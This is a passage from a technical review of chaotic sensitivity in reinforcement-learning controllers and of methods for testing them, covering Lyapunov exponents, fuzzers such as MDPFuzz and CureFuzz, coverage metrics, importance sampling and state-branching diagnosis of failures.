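Young and Pugeault trained three learning algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, three times on each of seven simulated tasks. In the three simpler tasks, the controller had to move a point to a target, balance a pole on a cart, or swing the pole up before balancing it. In the other four, a two-legged walker had to stand, walk or run, and a two-legged "cheetah" had to run. The researchers also measured each system with a controller that did nothing.

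The uncontrolled systems all had an exponent of zero. SAC and TD3 made the three simpler tasks stable, while Dreamer V3 made them mildly chaotic. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion in the four walker and cheetah tasks, although their controllers scored far better than doing nothing.

In one example, Young and Pugeault changed the walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005° in either direction. After about 50 steps, the runs had clearly separated, and their total rewards differed considerably. To grow from 0.0005° to 1° in 50 steps, a difference would need an average exponential growth rate of about 0.15 per step, close to the exponents they measured for Dreamer V3 on the walker tasks.

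Rewards don't always diverge when states do. Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the sequence of rewards, and this exponent was negative in the three simpler tasks, even for Dreamer V3. For example, a cart can follow a different path in each run while the pole stays up in all of them. In the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward exponent was positive too. When Young and Pugeault varied the size of a single small change to the walker's start, the total reward jumped irregularly, and some runs scored badly although the average was high.

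Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 how such an irregular return surface can arise. Many training methods multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count less. If runs separate faster than the discount shrinks later rewards, which happens when λ₁ > −ln γ, the total reward can become a fractal function of the start. For γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01 per step. Above it, the only guarantee is that changing the start by δ changes the total by at most a constant times δ^α, where α = −ln γ / λ₁. When λ₁ is 0.1, α is also about 0.1, so making the start ten times more precise lowers this limit by only about a fifth.

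The result describes the worst case for runs that never end. Wang and colleagues note that for runs of limited length with smooth physics, the surface is smooth at a fine enough scale. It can still be so steep that a tester can't, in practice, distinguish it from a surface that isn't smooth.

### Training against divergence

Dreamer V3 learns a model of the simulated world and trains its controller on the model's predictions. Young and Pugeault had the model predict three possible futures from the same state and penalised the controller when these differed. The table shows how this changed the exponent and the reward, which can reach 1,000.

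| Task | Exponent, ordinary training | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole, swing up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
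| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The penalty helped most with the standing walker, where a difference of 0.0001 would take about 141 steps to grow to 1, instead of 55. The gains in the other tasks were mostly small, and the exponent for the pole swing-up rose. Only the first task became stable. The penalised controllers still handled noisy observations better in four of six tasks, and about equally well in the other two.

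*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reduced divergence much further. They recorded 128 runs of a trained controller from different starts and selected the run with the highest reward. They then trained the controller further, rewarding it only for staying close to that run and moving along it. The table shows their results for two walking tasks, one with the two-legged walker and one with a humanoid.

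| Algorithm and task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, walker | 0.066 | 0.005 | 976 | 974 |
| SAC, humanoid | 0.192 | 0.003 | 920 | 940 |
| PPO, walker | 0.046 | 0.053 | 961 | 904 |
| PPO, humanoid | 0.012 | 0.005 | 28 | 4 |

With SAC, a difference of 0.0001 in the humanoid's state would originally have grown to 1 in about 48 steps. After the extra training, it would take about 2,700 steps, longer than the 1,000-step test. Young and Pugeault attribute the original chaos to the reward, which depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso and leaves the rest of the body free to vary. In their summary, they say the method reduces chaos roughly tenfold for both algorithms without hurting performance, but only the SAC results support this.

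Other recent work has found trained controllers that make runs converge. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied controllers with memory in mazes and simple video games. They made small changes to the state of the game or the memory, then measured how these changes grew or shrank over 1,000 steps. The exponents were consistently negative for trained controllers and positive for networks with random weights. However, the controllers replayed the same level, and each restart returned the game to the same state, which probably helped the runs converge. In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026), trained controllers had to bring an object to a target position or orientation. Near the target, small errors eventually shrank by at least 12% per step in all 94 controlled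 systems evaluated.

Training therefore doesn't always make a simulation sensitive to its start. The stable results mostly come from tasks with a fixed target or a repeated routine, and the chaotic ones mostly come from walking and running, where the reward permits many movements.

### From a positive exponent to a failure

If the tester measures an exponent of 0.1 for the walker that falls at the block, that doesn't establish that chaos caused the fall. Dreamer V3's walker had an exponent of 0.16 and still averaged 949 out of 1,000. Two runs may soon diverge and still both clear the block. Divergence affects the outcome only if it carries one of the runs across the failure boundary.

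How sensitive a controller looks also depends on how success is measured. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) proves, roughly, that a closed loop keeps nearby runs together exactly when its total reward varies smoothly with the start for every suitable reward, including one chosen to expose differences between runs. A controller whose runs diverge may therefore look reliable under one definition of success and erratic under another.

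The average growth rate can also be negative even when differences grow rapidly for a short period. Suppose differences between walker runs shrink at a rate of 0.05 per step for 20 steps, grow at 0.5 per step for the 10 steps in which the leg crosses the block, and shrink at 0.05 per step for the remaining 170. The average is (−1 + 5 − 8.5)/200 ≈ −0.02, so the system counts as stable. But by the time the leg has crossed, an initial difference of 0.1 mm has grown to about 5 mm (0.1 × e⁴), enough to catch a toe. *UF-RNN* (2025) found similar peaks in a robot controller that predicts its own future. The exponents of its predictions rose at critical moments such as grasping a doorknob, but they describe the controller's internal state, not the physical motion.

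The tester can avoid this problem by measuring growth over a short window. Over K steps from step t, the rate is

λ(t, K) = (1/K) ln(|δₜ₊ₖ| / |δₜ|), with k = K

The averaging window should end before the walker falls. If the walker falls at step 60 of a 1,000-step run, the usual average over the whole run mostly covers steps when the walker is lying on the floor.

A low exponent doesn't mean that a controller works, either. Before the extra training, PPO's humanoid had an exponent of 0.012, compared with 0.192 for SAC's, but it scored 28 points and SAC's scored 920. It was much less sensitive because it reliably failed to walk. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) maps similar failures in grid worlds, where a controller must reach a given square. For one goal, the controller failed from every start because all its paths led to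 other places and stayed there.

For the walker, a tester would learn more from comparing two runs with almost the same start, one that falls and one that clears the block, than from the exponent alone. If the difference between them stays below a millimetre until the foot lands and then grows to several centimetres, the sensitivity affects the outcome at the landing.

### Does sensitivity excuse the controller?

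One of the main purposes of feedback is to keep small disturbances small, so a developer who argues that a walker has the skill but had an unlucky start may be overlooking a weakness in its controller. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2018) compared two controllers for the same simulated two-legged robot. After a small forward push, the robot fell under a conventional controller but recovered and kept walking under one that combined the conventional method with learning. Because the robot and the push were the same, the fall under the conventional controller was avoidable.

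In Young and Pugeault's comparison with uncontrolled systems, the exponents became positive only once a controller was acting. This supports the same view, but less strongly than it seems to. A walker that takes no actions collapses, and if it lies 1 mm further along a level floor, it stays 1 mm further along, which is enough to explain an exponent of zero. Small differences have much larger effects on a walker that is standing up.

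In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to seek out states in which differences would grow fastest if feedback stopped. With no other reward, the controllers learned to swing pendulums upright and keep them there. The upright position was both useful and the most sensitive, and feedback made it possible to hold. Some systems are sensitive even in simple tasks. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), performance is a fractal function of the controller's settings for a double pendulum but a smooth function for a single pendulum.

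A fairer baseline is the same motion without feedback. The tester records the walker's actions, replays them unchanged from slightly different starts and measures the exponent. This sets K to zero in the formula at the beginning of this section, leaving only A, the physics. The tester then measures the exponent again with the controller choosing the actions. If it falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the controller suppresses most of the natural growth, and a difference of 0.0001 takes 184 steps to reach size 1 instead of 46. If it rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the controller creates most of the sensitivity. Simchowitz and colleagues' imitators are an extreme case, because the physics alone would have made their errors die out.

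A controller that suppresses most of the growth may still be at fault if another could suppress more. For example, after further training, SAC's humanoid walked with about one-fiftieth of its original exponent and a slightly higher reward. The network, body and physics were the same, so most of the original sensitivity was avoidable.

A controller that can pass an obstacle on either side must switch from left to right somewhere, so two nearly identical starts will sometimes lead to very different routes. A developer can't reasonably demand that this never happen, but it need not cause a crash. De Priester and colleagues trained two controllers with overlapping areas, one for each side, and let the vehicle change sides only when it left the area of its current controller. Measurement errors of the size they had allowed for could then no longer make the vehicle switch back and forth.

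A controller can't respond to a difference too small for its sensors to detect, and if the difference then grows too quickly, there may be no time to act. To attribute the walker's failure to this limit rather than a missing skill, a developer would have to show that no controller with the same sensors and motors could have recovered. This is the feasibility question again, applied to a small region of starts instead of a single one.

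Blaming a failure on an unlucky start is even less justified outside the simulator, because nobody can place a real robot to within a tenth of a millimetre. Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that the distribution of total rewards can change gradually with the start even when individual runs diverge, provided that noise blurs the differences between nearby states. Real robots usually have such noise. If the walker falls from about half the starts within a centimetre of 2.00 m, a real copy placed there by hand will fall about half the time, assuming the simulator is accurate.

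## How much of the range of starts must be tested?

The 40 starts in the perturbation test were all within a centimetre of 2.00 m. Suppose the walker has to cope with any distance between 1 m and 4 m. One controller falls only between 1.99 m and 2.01 m, while another falls from every distance in the range. Both would fall in all 40 runs, and more runs this close to 2.00 m would not distinguish them, even though the first controller fails from only 0.7% of the range.

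To find out how common the failure is, the tester has to estimate the failure rate over the whole range:

p = ∫ F(s) μ(s) ds

F(s) is the probability that the controller fails from start s. If nothing is random, this probability is either 0 or 1. The tester has to choose the function μ, which gives the weight of each start. With equal weight for every starting distance, a controller that fails only from starts between 1.8 m and 2.2 m has a failure rate of 13%. If technicians place the real walker in that range nine times out of ten, the same controller fails 90% of the time.

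### Random and evenly spread starts

The simplest method is to draw n starts independently from μ, run the controller from each and take the share of failures. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests would be p. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or just under one percentage point for 1,000 starts and a failure rate of 10%. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so a tester who varies the walker's distance, speed and ten joint angles needs no more runs than one who varies only the distance. The binomial bounds from the section on replay also apply.

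Random sampling also finds large failing regions quickly. If a region makes up 1% of the range, 299 random starts have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A region of 0.1% takes about 3,000 starts for the same chance. The method needs many more runs when failures are rarer than that. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot, Go2, with a failure rate of about 0.036%. At that rate, finding one failure takes about 2,800 random runs on average, and finding 100 takes about 280,000.

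Latin hypercube sampling spreads the starts more evenly. It divides the range of each variable into as many bins as there are starts, then places exactly one start in every bin of every variable. Here is one possible result for four starts that vary in distance and initial speed:

| Speed | 1.00–1.75 m | 1.75–2.50 m | 2.50–3.25 m | 3.25–4.00 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 m/s | | × | | |
| 0.2–0.3 m/s | | | | × |
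| 0.1–0.2 m/s | × | | | |
| 0–0.1 m/s | | | × | |

Each row and each column contains one start. The sampler produces this pattern by shuffling the speed bins, pairing each with a distance bin and picking a random point in each chosen cell.

If the walker falls from every start in the nearest distance bin, whatever its speed, these four runs always include exactly one fall, so they give the correct failure rate of 25%. Four independent random starts would miss that bin 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The advantage disappears when a failure depends on a combination of variables. If the walker falls in only one of the 16 cells, three-quarters of the possible Latin hypercubes miss it and the rest give an estimate of 25%, although the estimates still average to the correct rate of 6.25%.

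The estimate is unbiased under equal weights because each start, on its own, is equally likely to land anywhere in the range. But the starts are not independent, so binomial bounds no longer hold exactly. A tester can instead draw several separate Latin hypercubes and see how much their results differ.

Mehta and colleagues used this kind of sampling in AIProbe, their tool for separating agent errors from infeasible tasks. On *Bipedal Walker*, they ran ten sets of 10,000 tasks and found an average of 7,880 failures per set, with a spread of about 211 between sets. Independent starts would have given a spread of about 41. AIProbe first draws the surroundings and then several tasks within each, so tasks that shared surroundings probably tended to succeed or fail together. As a result, 10,000 such tasks give a much less precise estimate of the failure rate than 10,000 independent ones would.

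### Searching for failures

A fuzzer is a program that generates large numbers of test inputs in the hope of triggering a failure. Guided fuzzers use the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. MDPFuzz, a well-known fuzzer for learned controllers from 2022, works roughly like this:

1. Draw random starts and run the controller from each. Run it again from a slightly changed copy, and record how much the total reward differs. This difference is the start's sensitivity.
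2. Pick a start from the pool, favouring those with high sensitivity, and change it slightly.
3. Run the controller from the changed start. If it fails, record the failure.
4. If it doesn't fail, add the changed start to the pool if it scored lower than the original or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states. Return to step 2.

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a competing method called CureFuzz. It trains one neural network to imitate another with fixed random weights. The first network's error is larger on states it has rarely been trained on, so the error measures how unfamiliar a run is. CureFuzz favours starts that lead to unfamiliar runs, low rewards, or very different final states when the start is changed slightly.

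Both fuzzers therefore look for sensitive starts. A start deep inside a broad failing region has low sensitivity if the walker falls in the same way from every start around it. So the failures the fuzzers collect may lie close to the failure boundary more often than a random sample of failures would. A tester who sees mostly such failures could mistake a missing skill for sensitivity to the start.

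The share of failures in a guided search is also a biased estimate of the failure rate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the usual statistics assume outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, an assumption that fails when earlier results steer later tests. *STADS* (2018) found in an experiment with a fuzzer for ordinary software that adaptive sampling biased an estimate of how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer had covered, although the bias shrank as the search went on. The bias can go either way. When Kang and colleagues tested a *Bipedal Walker* controller, 1.81% of randomly generated tests ended in a valid crash, compared with 1.04% to 5.56% for five guided methods.

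Quality-diversity search looks for failures that differ from one another. A common version, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid whose axes describe the controller's behaviour, such as how far the walker gets and how much its body tilts. Each cell stores the start that produced the lowest reward for that kind of behaviour. The search alters stored starts, runs the controller from the altered versions, and keeps any that fill an empty cell or produce a lower reward than the start already in the cell.

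In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) compared MAP-Elites with random testing and MDPFuzz, giving each method 5,000 tests. On *Bipedal Walker*, MAP-Elites found 30% more failing starts than random testing, and MDPFuzz found 17% more, but the number of distinct faulty behaviours hardly differed between the methods. In a moon-landing game, MAP-Elites found up to 206% more failing starts and 189% more faulty behaviours.

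A search can also discard the starts that would reveal a missing skill. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searched for scenes in which robot-arm controllers often fail, and ran each scene four times. They wanted successful runs for later training, so they set a scene's failure rate to zero if all four runs failed. Under this rule, a scene in which the controller fails 90% of the time has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being given a failure rate of zero, and a scene in which it always fails is certain to be given one.

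### Correcting for a biased search

A tester can favour risky starts and still get an unbiased estimate by controlling the probability of choosing each one. This is importance sampling. If μₚ is the distribution that the tester actually draws from, each failure counts with the weight

w(s) = μ(s) / μₚ(s)

Suppose early tests suggest that the walker falls mainly between 1.98 m and 2.07 m, a band that makes up 3% of the range. The tester draws 500 starts from this band and 500 from the whole range. About 515 of the 1,000 starts land in the band, and the walker falls from 206 of them but from none outside it. The raw failure rate is 20.6%, but each start in the band was about 17 times as likely to be drawn as under plain random sampling, so each fall counts as only 0.058 of a fall. The corrected estimate is 206 × 0.058 / 1,000 ≈ 1.2%, which matches a 40% failure rate in 3% of the range.

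The half drawn from the whole range protects against a wrong guess about where the failures are, and it keeps every weight at or below 2. One fall outside the band would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, note that binomial bounds don't apply to such weighted results. They derived a replacement. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate is no higher than

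Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here Z̄ is the corrected estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, N is the number of runs and W is the largest possible weight. In a simulated braking task, this bound approached the true failure rate much faster than a binomial bound did as the number of runs grew.

With few runs, the last term dominates. In the walker example, importance sampling gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.1%, while 12 falls in 1,000 plain random runs would give a binomial bound of about 1.9%. With 100,000 runs and the same proportions, importance sampling gives a slightly tighter bound. In the original example, it also shows the tester 206 failures instead of 12, which may be more useful than a tighter bound.

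### Counting the cells

Coverage measures how much of the range the tests have reached. The usual method divides each of D variables into b bins, which gives b^D cells, and reports the share of cells that contain at least one test:

coverage = cells reached / b^D

Some studies count only starts, while others include every state that the runs pass through.

If each starting variable is divided into 100 bins, one variable gives 100 cells, two give 10,000 and five give 10 billion. Testing 10,000 starts would cover at most a millionth of the five-variable grid. At one run per second, testing one start in every cell would take 317 years.

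The result also depends heavily on bin width. He and colleagues measured the coverage of the same CureFuzz tests with three bin sizes, on tasks including the aircraft task, ACAS Xu. The cell counts below assume that ACAS Xu has five variables, as Mehta and colleagues describe it.

| Bins per variable | Cells in total | Coverage | Cells reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 11% | about 340 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.2% | about 1,200 |
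| 100 | 10 billion | 0.0006% | about 60,000 |

Finer bins separate the tested states into more cells, but the total number of cells grows much faster, so coverage falls. Low coverage does not make an estimate of the failure rate less accurate. A random sample of 10,000 starts can measure a 10% failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points even if it reaches only a millionth of the cells.

A tester can keep the grid small by dividing up the controller's internal activity instead of the starting conditions. Zhao and colleagues varied 25 numbers in each scene, including object positions, lighting and the camera's pose. They summarised the controller's internal activity at its first step in two numbers and divided the range of each into 100 bins. This gives 10,000 cells, whereas dividing all 25 scene numbers the same way would give 10⁵⁰. However, physically different scenes share a cell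 if they produce similar internal activity.

### High coverage with few failures

Mehta and colleagues compared AIProbe's coverage and failures with those of the two fuzzers. The table gives their totals for three tasks, with the coverage figures as printed.

| Task | Method | Failures | Coverage as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bipedal Walker* | MDPFuzz | 126 | 0.065 |
| | CureFuzz | 658 | 0.42 |
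| | AIProbe | 7,880 | 0.003 |
| ACAS Xu | MDPFuzz | 183 | 0.000002 |
| | CureFuzz | 268 | 0.000006 |
| | AIProbe | 54 | 0.0081 |
| Flappy Bird | MDPFuzz | 12,000 | 45.9 |
| | CureFuzz | 1,492 | 22.3 |
| | AIProbe | 7,992 | 99.9 |

On *Bipedal Walker*, AIProbe seems to have found twelve times as many failures as CureFuzz with less than a hundredth of the coverage. Most of that coverage gap probably comes from a mistake about units. The fuzzers' numbers match those in He and colleagues' paper, which gives CureFuzz's coverage as 0.42%. If AIProbe's 0.003 is a fraction, it equals 0.3%, so the two methods covered almost the same share. The Flappy Bird figures can only be percentages, so the table does mix units.

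For *Bipedal Walker*, both papers measure coverage as the share of possible kinds of terrain that the walker met, instead of dividing the variables into bins. Mazouni and colleagues describe the terrain as 15 positions with four possible types each, which allows about a billion sequences. AIProbe's 10,000 tasks could cover at most 0.001% of those, so AIProbe must have calculated its coverage from a smaller total.

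The failure counts are also hard to compare. AIProbe ran 10,000 tasks per set, while the fuzzers ran for 12 hours. In AIProbe's tests, the walker had to stay upright and cross the terrain for 2,000 steps, and the planner could not check which *Bipedal Walker* tasks were solvable. The controller it tested failed 79% of the time. Kang and colleagues' controller only had to stay up for 300 steps, and it failed from 1.6% of random starts. Such a large difference must come mainly from the controllers, the terrain or the definition of success, so it doesn't show that AIProbe is better at finding failures.

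The ACAS Xu figure has a similar problem. The table gives a coverage of 0.0081, but by Mehta and colleagues' formula, 10,000 starts in five dimensions can cover at most 0.000001.

Two other comparisons are fairer because each comes from a single study. In Mehta and colleagues' ACAS Xu tests, the controller failed 4,890 of the 10,000 tasks that GPT-4o wrote to make it fail, but only 483 of AIProbe's. GPT-4o's tasks had about an eightieth of the coverage of AIProbe's, and some of them may have been infeasible. In He and colleagues' tests of controllers for cooperative navigation, the task with three agents, CureFuzz had almost three times the coverage of another method, G-Model, but found 85 collisions while G-Model found 185. G-Model had concentrated on starts near the edges of the allowed area, where collisions were evidently easy to produce.

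When failures occupy a small part of the range, a search that stays there finds many failures but reaches few cells, so coverage is a poor guide for a search meant to collect as many failures as possible. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* by removing the part of MDPFuzz that looks for unfamiliar sequences of states. They first found serious bugs in the original program. On one task, its pool of starting states filled up with the final states of earlier runs, and many new tests therefore began when the task was almost over.

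After they fixed the bugs, the simpler version found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of the four original tasks. They then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The simpler version always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz, with 175% more in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. On every task except CARLA, MDPFuzz spent more time computing coverage than running tests.

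### Random testing against five fuzzers

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a larger comparison of random testing and five guided methods. They gave each method 12 hours on Mountain Car, Bipedal Walker and CARLA, and repeated every search five times. All methods used the same initial starts and hardware, and they used an updated version of MDPFuzz. A crash counted only if a second controller succeeded in the same scenario. The table shows the average number of crashes.

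| Method | How it chooses starts | Mountain Car | *Bipedal Walker* | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Without guidance | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | Changes sensitive starts | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| CureFuzz | Favours unfamiliar runs | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual starts with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |
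| QDFuzz | Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |

Random testing came second on the first two tasks and beat two of the five fuzzers even on CARLA. It is fast because it computes nothing between runs. On *Bipedal Walker*, it completed about 445,000 tests in 12 hours, while SeqDivFuzz completed 7,400.

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's lead to its speed. Speed explains why it beat the slower fuzzers, but not why it beat random testing, which ran more tests on all three tasks. MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing because a larger share of its tests failed (3.3% against 1.8% on Bipedal Walker). On Mountain Car, the two methods' crash totals differ by only 2%. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's average of 291 crashes has a standard deviation of about 160 across five searches, so a single search could easily have found fewer crashes than random testing.

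CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes on *Bipedal Walker* in each of the five repetitions, the same as the number of initial starts. It probably stopped using each start once that start had produced a crash. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard starts aggressively and ran out of them within eight hours on this task. CureFuzz's total therefore depends more on how it discards starts than on how many failures exist. The ranking also conflicts with the results of He and colleagues, who found 658 crashes with CureFuzz and 126 with the original MDPFuzz on the same task. Their comparison did not include random testing.

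### Many crashes, few behaviours

All 11,945 of MDPFuzz's *Bipedal Walker* crashes were "unique" by Kang and colleagues' definition, which counts two crashes as different if the start or the path differs at all. By that definition, if the hypothetical walker trips over the block from 2.000 m and again from 2.001 m, it has had two unique crashes.

To count the kinds of crash, they first compressed each recorded run into a few numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the runs vary most. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar runs. MDPFuzz's crashes formed 13 groups on average, with roughly 900 crashes per group. Random testing's 8,026 crashes and QDFuzz's 7,330 each formed about 16 groups. The additional crashes that MDPFuzz found did not increase the variety.

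If thousands of failing starts lead to only a handful of behaviours, this suggests that the controller has a few general weaknesses, since thousands of unrelated faults would probably make it fail in many more ways. Kang and colleagues looked at examples from two groups of failures. In one, the walker moved slowly, lost its support and fell forwards. In the other, it leaned back, failed to recover and fell backwards. A developer could reasonably begin by treating these as two problems.

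Crashes in the same group don't necessarily have the same cause, because a two-legged machine can fall in only so many ways. Suppose the walker catches its toe on the block in 300 runs, half because it doesn't lift its foot high enough and half because it lifts it high enough but too late. The recorded paths may look almost the same, although the two faults need different training. One fault can also produce several groups, for example if a late step leads to a forward fall at high speed and a backward fall at low speed.

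The search itself can make crashes look alike, because a fuzzer that changes its starts only slightly will produce many similar runs. Random testing doesn't have this problem, so its 16 groups are better evidence of how the controller usually fails.

The number of groups also depends on the method. Kang and colleagues chose it with the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each run lies to its own group than to the nearest other group. The score requires at least two groups, so the method can't return fewer than 2, even if the runs have no natural grouping. Three of the fuzzers got exactly 2 groups on *Bipedal Walker*, which may just mean that the method found no clear groups. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), on which Kang and colleagues based their measure, pads shorter runs with zeros to make them equally long. With such padding, two identical stumbles can land in different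 groups because one happened later.

Some of these problems are avoidable. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) clusters the failures from all methods together, so it counts each method's failures against the same groups. It also repeats the clustering ten times and averages the results, because the algorithm is partly random.

### Reading a map of failures

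With only two variables, a tester can map the whole range. In their replication of MDPFuzz, Mazouni and colleagues ran a moon-landing controller from 4 million evenly spaced starts, which differed in the sideways and vertical force on the spacecraft. The controller failed from about 0.5% of them, and the failures clustered in certain areas, including one corner of the map. The same spacing with five variables would require 32 million billion runs.

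A map like this shows where the failures lie, how much of the range they occupy and which parts nobody has tried. Several runs per cell can help separate a missing skill from start sensitivity. Suppose the tester divides the walker's 3 m range into 100 cells of 3 cm and runs ten random starts in each. If the walker falls in all ten runs in 20 neighbouring cells, it has a failing region about 60 cm wide, as it would with a missing skill. If it falls in three to seven runs in many cells, the outcome depends on differences smaller than 3 cm.

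Even a cell with ten successes isn't necessarily safe. If the walker falls when it starts within a 1 mm band in the cell, ten random starts will all miss that band 71% of the time.

A random sample can put an upper bound on the overall failure rate, but it can't show which untested cells contain the failures. If a controller succeeds from all 10,000 random starts, its failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. In a grid of 10 billion cells, it could still fail every time in about 3 million cells.

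The map can't show why the failures happen either. Suppose the walker falls from every start between 1.0 m and 1.3 m. The map would look the same whether the walker can't shorten its stride, its camera can't see a block that close, or the distance is too short for any controller to build up enough speed.

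## What evidence shows that a skill is missing?

A missing skill is a claim about a particular manoeuvre, so a map of failing starts is not enough. The tester has to show that the controller fails at that manoeuvre and could manage the rest of the task. The evidence is strongest when all of the following hold:

- From many solvable starts, the controller goes wrong at the same stage of the task.
- It completes the task if something else carries it past that stage.
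- It still fails if the stage begins from a favourable state, for example with the walker's foot planted at a good distance from the block.

Without the last of these, the walker might be able to step over blocks but arrive at them badly.

### Naming the stage and the type of error

The failure stage is the step of a task at which a run goes decisively wrong, which can be well before the visible failure. For example, the walker may fall while swinging its trailing leg because its leading foot came down too close to the block. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divided robot tasks into stages, and two experts labelled the earliest decisive stage in each failed run where they could identify it. They agreed on 92% of their labels, and a third expert settled the rest.

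The share of runs that fail at a stage also depends on how many runs get that far. In one of the tasks, a simulated robot has to arrange three blocks by size. A controller called FastWAM failed in 66% of its 50 runs while grasping the smallest block, and in 16% while placing a block. Only about a third of the runs got past the first grasp, and about half of those then failed at placing, so a developer who repaired only the grasp would still have a poor controller.

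Zhang and colleagues also sort failures by type. In a planning failure, the controller pursues the wrong target or does things in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it attempts the right action but doesn't complete it. Suppose a robot should put clothes in a basket. More practice at grasping cloth won't help if the robot grabs the basket instead, but it might help if the robot picks up the clothes and drops them. These labels describe visible behaviour, so they can't show why a gripper closed in the wrong place.

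### Branching from a saved state

A simulator can return to the middle of a failed run, which makes it possible to test each stage separately. The procedure is as follows:

1. Save the full state every few steps during the run.
2. Restore a state from shortly before the failure, and check that it matches the saved one exactly.
3. Let the original controller continue, with its memory restored too. If nothing is random, it should fail exactly as before.
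4. Restore the state again and let a different controller take over.
5. If that controller fails, move the handover earlier until it succeeds. If it succeeds, try later handovers as well.

Recent benchmarks contain most of these parts. *FailPoint-X* (2026) restores the midpoint of each labelled failure interval and verifies that the restored MuJoCo state exactly matches the original. It also clears stored observations and the queue of planned actions, so that a controller doesn't start by executing an old plan. *RoboRecover* (2026) instead replays the recorded actions up to the chosen moment, which requires a repeatable simulator. *SimPT* (2026) saves a snapshot from each stage of the task. After a failure, it restores the snapshot from the furthest stage reached and lets a hand-programmed expert try to finish the task. If the expert fails, it works back through the earlier stages.

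Working backwards makes sense because a successful takeover proves more than a failed one. In a deterministic simulator, a successful takeover at step 44 proves that the task was solvable from every earlier step, since a controller could repeat the recorded actions up to step 44 and continue from there. A failed takeover may only mean that the second controller wasn't good enough. That controller might fail from step 20 and succeed from step 30, so bisection could miss the latest success.

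Suppose the walker starts at 2.00 m, lifts its leading foot at step 40, catches its toe at step 48 and has fallen by step 60. A second controller can save it by taking over at step 44, but not at any later step. Success was therefore still possible at step 44, and possibly later. The foot was already in the air by then, so the approach had not made the task impossible, and the decisive error probably lies in the swing. If the last successful rescue had been from step 25, the tester would suspect the approach.

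This locates the error in one run. The tester then repeats the procedure from, say, 30 solvable starts across the whole range. If the last rescue comes during the swing in 27 of them, the walker usually fails at the same stage. If it comes at a different stage each time, a single missing skill is unlikely.

Hybrid runs, in which the two controllers share the task, can then separate a poor swing from a poor approach:

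| Approach | Step over the block | Result if the original can't lift its foot high enough | Result if the original approaches badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Second controller | Usually clears | Often falls |
| Second controller | Original | Falls | Usually clears |
| Second controller | Second controller, then the original walks on | Reaches the end | Reaches the end |

If the original controller takes over from several nearly identical favourable states and clears the block from only some of them, it is sensitive to the stage's starting state.

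The second row has a weakness because the second controller may hand over in a posture that the original has never encountered, which alone could make the original fall. To check, the tester can remove the block and repeat the handover. If the original now walks on normally, the posture was not the problem. If the original has any successful runs, taking the favourable states from those is better still.

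### Letting the same controller try again

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested whether a failing controller could recover when restarted from states saved during its failed runs. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. OpenVLA normally takes its highest-scoring action, so continuing from a saved state would have reproduced the failure. The researchers therefore sampled actions from its probabilities. They ran four continuations from each of 838 saved states in 51 failed runs.

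The point of no return is the earliest tested state such that at most 10% of continuations succeed from it and from each later tested state. With four continuations per state, all four must fail. A state from which the controller recovers a quarter of the time would still produce four failures 32% of the time (0.75⁴), so each estimate is rough.

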